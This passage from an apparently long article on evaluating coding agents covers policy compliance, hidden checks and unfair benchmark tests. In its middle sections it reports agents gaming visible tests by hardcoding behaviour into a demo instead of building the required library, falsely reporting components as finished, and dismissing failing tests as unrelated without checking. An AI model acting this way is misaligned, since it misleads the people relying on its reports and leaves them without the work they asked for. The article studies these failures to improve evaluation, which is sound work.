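At first, the agents were given only the web address of the policies and an instruction to consult them. They tried to fetch a policy document in 28.9% of runs and retrieved any policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on output length. Even so, the agents complied with 56% to 58% of the policies that applied. Since they had seldom read the policies, most of this compliance must have come from habits that happened to match them.

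The researchers then put all of a project's policies in one local file. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

| Agent program | Compliance with web address only | Compliance with local file | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 55.7% | 64.4% | 8.7 points |
| OpenHands | 58.2% | 67.0% | 8.8 points |

Dang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.75 percentage points (written as "8.75%"), a relative increase of about 15%. In runs that solved the task, the average number of broken policies fell from 7.7 to 6.6. Unlike the hints in SusVibes, the extra instructions hardly affected whether the code worked.

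Providing the policies therefore removed only about a fifth of the violations. The true share may be somewhat larger, because Kimi K2.5 opened the policy file in only 43% of its mini-SWE-agent runs and gained just 1 point there. GPT-5.6 Luna, which opened it every time, gained almost 16. The checking programs may also have reported some of the remaining violations by mistake. Two reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of these programs, and 64% of all the checks only approximate the rule they test.

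The gain also depended heavily on the kind of policy. The ranges below give the results for the two agent programs:

| Kind of policy | Compliance with web address only | Compliance with local file |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 15–21% | 27–31% |
| Release notes and descriptions of changes | 36–40% | 52–59% |
| Automatic checks of code quality | 41–42% | 54–56% |
| Commits | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Documentation | 62–63% | 61–63% |
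| Tests | 67–71% | 71–75% |
| Specialised changes | 71–73% | 69–74% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 85–86% |

Agents broke the policies on AI use most often, even when they had the file. Django, for instance, asks contributors to disclose which AI tools they used and what for. The rule is explicit, and following it takes a sentence or two and doesn't conflict with fixing a bug. Neither Veit's hypothesis nor a lack of explicitness explains why agents ignore such a rule but follow equally small ones about commit messages. Perhaps models reproduce patterns from older code, written by people who had no AI tools to disclose, but the study didn't test that.

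In a real company, the rules may not be written down in one place. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments in a simulated firm with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a short briefing and must find out the rest by asking people and reading workplace records. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the decisive requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed only 7 and 8 assignments.

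Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Xuan reports that agents did not follow up when a colleague put off answering.

Agents miss some requirements because they fail to find them, but that doesn't seem to explain every miss. When GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving received every requirement at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests for new behaviour but completed no more assignments. The completion measure can hide real progress, because an assignment counts as complete only if everything works. Still, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as done failed their tests, and the agents had presumably found those requirements.

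### Giving agents the tests

An evaluator could instead let the agent run the hidden tests while it works. This makes the tests visible and can cause the agent to neglect whatever they don't measure.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked Copilot CLI to rebuild an interactive data table in Angular, a framework for web applications. The task text required a reusable library that other developers could use in their own programs. A suite of 222 tests compared the table's behaviour with the original's. In some runs, the agent could run these tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

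The tests had to click on a page that used the library, so the agents that ran them built a small demo application to display the table. An agent could then write the table's behaviour directly into the demo and pass the tests without a working library.

The researchers examined four parts of each submission, including sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demo relied on the library. A demo "bypassed" the library if it did the library's job itself for at least one part.

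| What the agent had | Model | Tests passed out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

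Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222, and seven of those 11 bypassed the library in at least one part. The twelfth run, which scored 161, never used the tests and delivered a genuine but incomplete library, much like the runs without access.

The researchers confirmed the shortcut by disabling the library. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 submission, but 12 of them failed in a Claude submission that used its library properly.

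The task text stated the requirement outright, so these agents had not overlooked it. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the program that runs the tests). In another, the agent reported that it had finished a set of reusable components, but it had written a single 1,758-line file with no library. Ma and colleagues think the plans suggest that the agents knowingly worked to the tests, but they point out that the final reports suggest the agents didn't notice what was missing.

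They don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed every one. But it is still test gaming, which doesn't require a flaw in the tests. More tests of the table's behaviour wouldn't have helped, because a demo can reproduce that behaviour too. A check that the demo imports the library and depends on it would have caught the problem.

The experiment involved one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common this is. Four of the six Claude runs with access to the tests got a perfect score and used the library throughout, so access doesn't always lead to a shortcut. Even those four left out things the tests didn't measure. None of the six included a package file for publishing the library or wrote its own unit tests, while all three Claude runs without access did both.

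### When agents test their own work

Agents can also write their own tests, but these are a surprisingly poor indicator of whether the code is right. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which involved building a feature and then extending it, in 2 to 10 stages overall. At each stage, the agent received a description of the required behaviour and the names to use. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the result.

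| How the stage ended | Share that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| The agent's own last tests passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's own last tests failed | 45.2% |
| All stages | 50.4% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the first two figures were 68.6% and 68.1%, so its own tests had almost no predictive value.

The result of the previous stage was a much better predictor of whether an agent would pass the hidden tests. Agents passed them 70.2% of the time after a successful stage, but only 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Among stages where the agent's own tests passed, these figures were only slightly higher, at 71.3% and 24.5%.

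A likely reason is that an agent writes the code and the tests from the same reading of the requirements. If it wrongly takes "delete the customer's data" to include invoices, it will write a test that checks that the invoices are gone, and the test will pass.

The first author examined 60 failed stages in which the agent's tests had covered every stated criterion and passed. In 34, the first expectation the code failed to meet was explicit in a specification the agent had received. In another 12 it followed from those specifications, and in 14 from the existing code. The author, who helped to build the benchmark, judged that the agent could have discovered the expectation in every case. In most of the 239 stages of this kind, the agent had written faulty logic, misread the specification or handled only some of the cases. These agents had the rules and tried to follow them, so most of these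 failures belong to the third route.

The 34 cases also show that stating a rule explicitly doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. They don't show whether explicit rules are easier to follow than implicit ones, because the sample contains only failures.

When their tests failed, agents often dismissed the failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before its changes. It had run the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some of these claims were probably correct, since nearly half of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

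Reviewing finished code doesn't seem to work much better. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether an implementation was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. The researchers also gave agents one chance to repair a failed submission. When told only that the submission had failed, the agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When the message also named the failing test, which pointed them to the requirement they had broken, they repaired between a quarter and a half.

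## When a hidden check is fair

A hidden-fail rate counts every hidden failure against the agent, but a sceptic would blame many of them on the benchmark. Whoever writes a hidden check usually has one particular solution in mind. If the check rejects patches for differing from that solution in ways the agent had no reason to avoid, the hidden-fail rate mostly measures how well the agent guesses what the evaluator was thinking.

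This objection gets stronger as agents improve. Suppose an agent passes the visible tests on 100 tasks, but 20 have unfair hidden checks that it can't pass. If the agent breaks a discoverable rule on 40% of the other 80 tasks, it has 52 hidden failures, of which 20 (38%) come from unfair checks. A much better agent might break such rules on only 5% of the 80. It would have 24 hidden failures, 83% of them from unfair checks. Its hidden-fail rate of 24% would look mediocre even though it broke a discoverable rule on only four tasks.

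### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

Evaluators have to hide something, or agents could fit their patches to the checks. *Relic* proposes that they may hide test instances but not task requirements. If a task asks for a program that handles all valid JSON, the evaluator can fairly test it on a JSON file the agent has never seen. But if the task asks for JSON and CSV support, and the hidden tests also require YAML, the evaluator has added a requirement. Similarly, a request to log an error doesn't justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

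The YAML example is based on a real task in CooperBench, a benchmark in which agents build two features that have to work together. The researchers audited all 652 pairs of features and found 38 faults of this general kind. A faulty feature can affect every pair that includes it, so the 38 faults affected 183 pairs (28%).

They call 21 of the faults definite defects. In one, a parameter is named `compress` in the task but `compression` in the tests. They class another 12 as ambiguities. For example, one task allows colons or hyphens as separators without specifying whether users may mix them, and the tests reject mixtures.

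The researchers audited the benchmark while running their own system on it, so they had an interest in the result. The exclusions moved their system from half a percentage point behind the best rival (63.0% against 63.5%) to almost five points ahead (79.1% against 74.4%). The rival had passed 54 of the 183 excluded pairs, so not all of those pairs were impossible. The exclusions may well be correct, but they would be more convincing if the auditors hadn't known which systems failed.

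It can be hard to tell whether a hidden check tests a new instance of a stated requirement or a new requirement. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding benchmark, separates the two by whether the agent could infer the behaviour from the instruction. Czech has a short, closed list of rules on where a line may not break, so the benchmark shows a few examples and tests the rest on unseen sentences. German VAT has a long list of exceptions that follow no general pattern, so the instruction for that task specifies the version of the law and the products, and the tests cover only those.

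*OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark for building browser games, deliberately gives each task four hidden requirements. Each must follow naturally from the task description, for instance as an edge case or an interaction between two parts of the game. Although they are called hidden requirements, most are probably closer to unseen instances of the stated design.

By the same reasoning, given the subscription firm's retention policy, an evaluator can fairly test the program on an unpaid, refunded or six-year-old invoice, but can't fairly require it to move invoices to a table called `archived_invoices`.

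### How common are unfair tests?

OpenAI published two audits in 2026. The first covered the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct patches. This figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because unfair tests are most likely to turn up among problems that a model often fails. If the other 362 problems all had sound tests, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

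The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher decided which were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. It withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

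One of the broken tasks is to print a table of contents. The examples in the task text start with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a program that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so even if it passed every sound one, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. This is partly because OpenAI's definition of "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also guess the missing detail or remember the original fix.

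*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) studied one type of unfair test, which depends on a name, file path or exact message that the description never mentions. Ding calls this a "specification-oracle gap" (an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right). The paper mainly examined *SWE-Milestone* (2026), in which agents develop a project through a series of milestones. Of the 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on an unstated name or path that an agent could not infer.

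A single hidden name can prevent tests from checking a program's behaviour. When Ding withheld one from the reference solution, the affected tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. In the published runs, parts of a project that depended on a hidden name failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that didn't.

### Loosening the tests

These audits identify tests that could reject a correct patch. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) also tried to count the real patches that such tests had rejected. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix these developers write would pass.

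The models answered on a scale of 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the tests check what the task describes, and 2 means they add only what a careful reader would infer. Tests that require one valid choice among several, such as an exact message, get a 3. Tests that depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, such as the name of an internal function, get a 4. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as overspecified if both models gave it at least a 3.

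On tasks with a known answer, the two models together flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The models flagged 5% of the tasks that nearly all of these submissions solved and 85% of those that none solved, which fits the sceptic's claim that unfair tests are concentrated among the remaining failures.

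Flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests and then regraded old patches from these submissions. They used only patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix. The loosened tests still had to fail on the original code and pass on the reference patch. As a control, they also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged.

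| Instructions to the model that loosened the tests | Flagged tasks: failed patches that then passed | Unflagged tasks: failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen what the reviewers found | 61% of 2,186 | Not applicable |
| Loosen one requirement, whether or not it is fair | Not applicable | 29% of 417 |
| Loosen only if necessary, without seeing any findings | 49% of 2,186 | 0% of 417 |

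In one flagged task, users of pylint, which checks Python code, asked for the tool to store its data in a standard folder. The test required a different folder, meant for temporary files. All 30 submissions failed, but they all passed once the test also accepted the folder named in the request.

The researchers interpret the 61% as an upper limit on how much credit the tests withheld, so it doesn't show that 61% of the rejected patches were correct. Loosening any test lets more patches through, as the 29% in the control group shows. The researchers read some of those control patches and found that most had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The same model loosened the tests and acted as one of the two judges, so the two steps aren't fully independent.

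The audits show that unfair tests are common in benchmarks built from old code changes. They are weaker evidence about hidden checks written for one operational rule. In four other benchmarks, Ding found unfair tests in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written for their tests. Checks written for a specific rule can still be unfair, since the rules that DevIntent removed from its task descriptions included several that nobody could have guessed.

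### Finding the rule is part of the job

The natural reply to the sceptic is that real tasks are never fully specified. A developer who asks for a deletion function won't copy the retention policy into the request, and a programmer who deletes invoices covered by that policy is still at fault, even if the request didn't mention them. A benchmark that put every rule in the task text would be fair, but it wouldn't test whether agents can find the rules.

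This reply is right about some unstated requirements and wrong about others:

| Degree | Example | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Delete the customer's uploads | No reply is needed, because the task states the rule |
| Documented | Keep invoices for seven years | Yes, if the agent could reach the policy and had a reason to look for it |
| Conventional | Don't let customers delete each other's accounts | Yes, where competent professionals agree on the rule |
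| Undiscoverable | Keep one reseller's invoices for ten years, as agreed by phone | No |

Information missing from a requirement is often elsewhere in the agent's workspace. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined 200 tests written by coding agents. Nearly all of them had missed planted faults because the written requirement left something out. In 120 cases, the missing information was in the workspace, for example in a sample file. In most of the other 80, it was only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed. A score that combines these cases is hard to interpret, because an agent that misses information in its workspace has been careless, but it could not have found information that was only in the removed tests.

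It can be unreasonable to expect anyone to find a document deep in a large repository, even if it is technically available. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) sensibly allows a condition that affects the grade to stay in a local document only if the instruction gives the agent a clear starting point for finding it. For the deletion function, "follow the policies in `/docs`" would be enough.

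The case for testing conventional requirements is weaker but still has merit. *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, encourages benchmark designers to leave out details that would be obvious to a human developer, to see what agents fail to assume. In its example, GPT-5.2-Codex's programs allowed an escape from the repository in 75% of a small number of runs. Few developers would need to be told to prevent that. But it's easy to call a requirement obvious after the fact, so an evaluator should first ask a few professionals what they would do, without showing them the check. If they disagree, the check is testing a preference. Even if they agree, it's best to report results on conventional requirements separately, because the agent had no written instruction to follow.

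The reply doesn't cover undiscoverable requirements. The firm should still check for the reseller's ten-year rule before merging a patch, but a failure isn't evidence that the agent is careless.

### A test of fairness

Ideally, a hidden check accepts every valid patch, meaning one that obeys the rule in any way the given material allows, and rejects all others. Accepting every valid patch makes the check fair to the agent, and rejecting the rest makes it useful to everyone else. Nobody can try every possible patch, but an evaluator can look for evidence that would expose the most likely faults. That leads to five practical requirements:

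1. The evaluator can quote the sentence that contains the rule, from material the agent was given.
2. The check accepts every implementation that this sentence allows.
3. A reference patch passes.
4. A bad candidate fails.
5. An independent person can solve the task from the same material, without seeing the check or the reference patch.

The first requirement excludes rules the agent could not have discovered, and it defines "valid". If a rule depends on two documents, the evaluator should quote both. Conventional rules don't meet this requirement, which is another reason to score them separately.

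Requirements 3 and 4, the usual calibration, are necessary but not enough. The pylint test accepted its reference patch and rejected the old code, but the test itself was still wrong.

Most unfair tests fail requirement 2. In one Django task, for example, a date form must not crash when somebody enters an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the form should return instead, but the test accepts only the text `0-0-0`. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their judges are a good way to find such problems. The judge lists everything the tests require of a patch and marks each item as settled by the task, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For every open item, the judge then tries to describe a reasonable fix that would fail. One such fix is enough to show that the test is overspecified. Running both judges on all the tasks cost $94, so expense is a weak reason to skip this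 step.

The fifth requirement guards against the evaluator's own knowledge, because a vague sentence can seem clear to someone who has read the check. Cuadron and Gupta reduced this problem by having two models attempt each task blind. When both failed, two other models compared the task's description with the hidden tests to find omissions. The researchers rewrote 294 descriptions this way. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 75 of these tasks blind, but technical failures interrupted its attempts at the other 219.

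Cuadron and Gupta's final benchmark also includes 575 descriptions that no model solved blind and in which the reviewing models found no omission. They call these "hard but fair". They may be right, but a reviewer who has seen the tests can't prove that the text is sufficient. A single independent solution would be better evidence. One person's failed attempt wouldn't prove the text insufficient, since people make mistakes, but the evaluator should find out why it failed.

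Sometimes a specification can't cover the hidden tests without also revealing the fix. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to fix real bugs and prove the fixes correct, describes a scikit-learn task with this problem. Operational rules seldom have it, because a policy can state that invoices must be kept without explaining how to write the deletion function.

### The role check again

Veit's hidden role check in the authorization task is a good test of these requirements because it failed the junior developer's patch for silently refusing a forbidden edit instead of throwing an error.

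The rule has a clear source in the authorization principles and the data classification document, the reference patch passes, and the bad candidate fails, so the check meets three of the five requirements.

The check fails the second requirement. A rule that a developer may not edit the billing code forbids the edit but doesn't specify what the user should see. Throwing an error is probably the better design, but silently refusing the edit also obeys the rule as Veit reports it. The check also hasn't met the fifth requirement, because the only person who tried the task did not get a full pass.

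For the check to stand, the design document would have to contain a sentence such as:

> If a request changes a field that the user's role may not edit, the program throws an error and saves none of the changes in that request.

The first half makes silent refusal a violation of a documented requirement. The second half covers requests that change both a permitted field and a forbidden one, which two careful programmers might otherwise handle differently. The documents should also state which of them takes priority, because the junior developer noticed a contradiction between them. Someone new to the task should then try it.

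Alternatively, Veit could keep the documents and loosen the check to look at the stored billing code:

```
try_update(developer, project, billingCode = "B-7")    # an error is allowed but not required
expect( stored(project).billingCode == old_code )

update(administrator, project, billingCode = "B-7")
expect( stored(project).billingCode == "B-7" )
```

All eight model patches would still fail, so the objection does not overturn Veit's main finding about this task. The junior developer's patch would probably pass, which would raise the human baseline to nine checks out of nine and show that a person can solve the task.

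The same approach would improve the checks on other companies' projects, which look for the words "Not found". The design document requires the program to respond as though the project did not exist, so the evaluator can test exactly that:

```
foreign = response_to( open(user, another_companys_project) )
missing = response_to( open(user, project_that_never_existed) )
expect( foreign == missing )
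```

This accepts "No such project" or any other wording, as long as an outsider can't tell the two cases apart. If the message repeats the project number, the evaluator must remove it before comparing. This check is also stricter in one way, because it would catch a program that returns "Not found" for someone else's project and "Unknown project" for one that never existed.

### Too weak or too strict

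A check that accepts faulty patches makes agents look better than they are, and one that rejects valid patches makes them look worse. A single hidden-fail rate can't show which is happening. Suppose 100 patches pass the visible tests, of which 70 obey the retention rule and 30 break it. Four different checks might give these results:

| Check | Faulty patches rejected | Valid patches rejected | Hidden-fail rate |
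|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% |
| Too weak | 15 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 15% |
| Too strict | 30 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 51% |
| Both | 15 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 30% |

The last check gives exactly the right failure rate, but it misses half of the faulty patches, and half of the patches it rejects are fine. An evaluator who only wanted an average might never notice these errors.

Fixing a check that is too strict often makes it too weak, and vice versa. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the pylint test, it would then accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location the request gives no reason to use. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), coding agents wrote checks from 291 specifications, and the best agent's checks were faithful to the specification on at most 63% of the tasks. Every agent detected violations on more tasks than it handled faithfully, by 11 to 22 percentage points, and the false alarms came from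 checks that asserted more than the specification required. Rewarding an agent only for catching faults would encourage it to write such checks.

Evaluators have to trade one error against the other mainly when they test a proxy, such as the wording of a message. Comparing the responses for foreign and missing projects is both fairer and stricter than searching for "Not found", because it tests the consequence the rule is about.

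Which error matters more depends on how the check is used. A firm that runs hidden checks before merging should worry most about faulty patches that pass, since rejecting a valid one only wastes some of a developer's time. Rejecting valid patches is the worse error if the check is used to show that agents neglect operational rules, because it counts those patches as evidence of neglect.

Overly strict tests may matter less for ranking agents, since every agent faces the same ones. Ding found that removing those tests left the order of agents on the SWE-Milestone leaderboard largely intact. But in Aggarwal and Hu's study, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted. The top submission solved only 43 more of the 500 tasks than the bottom one, so small corrections can reorder them.

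Many studies measure only one of the two errors. Yao and colleagues, for example, look for faulty patches that a benchmark accepted, and they assume that its tests require nothing beyond the task text. This assumption simplifies their method, but the audits show that it is often false. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For hidden checks, the trail should also report the share of valid patches that the check rejects and, separately, the share of faulty patches that it accepts.

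Estimating those rates requires reading a sample of the rejected patches and a sample of the accepted ones, ideally without knowing which agent wrote them. Shen and colleagues did something close to this with the Codex patches in PatchBench and found that the benchmark's checks are slightly too lenient, which the headline scores could not have shown.
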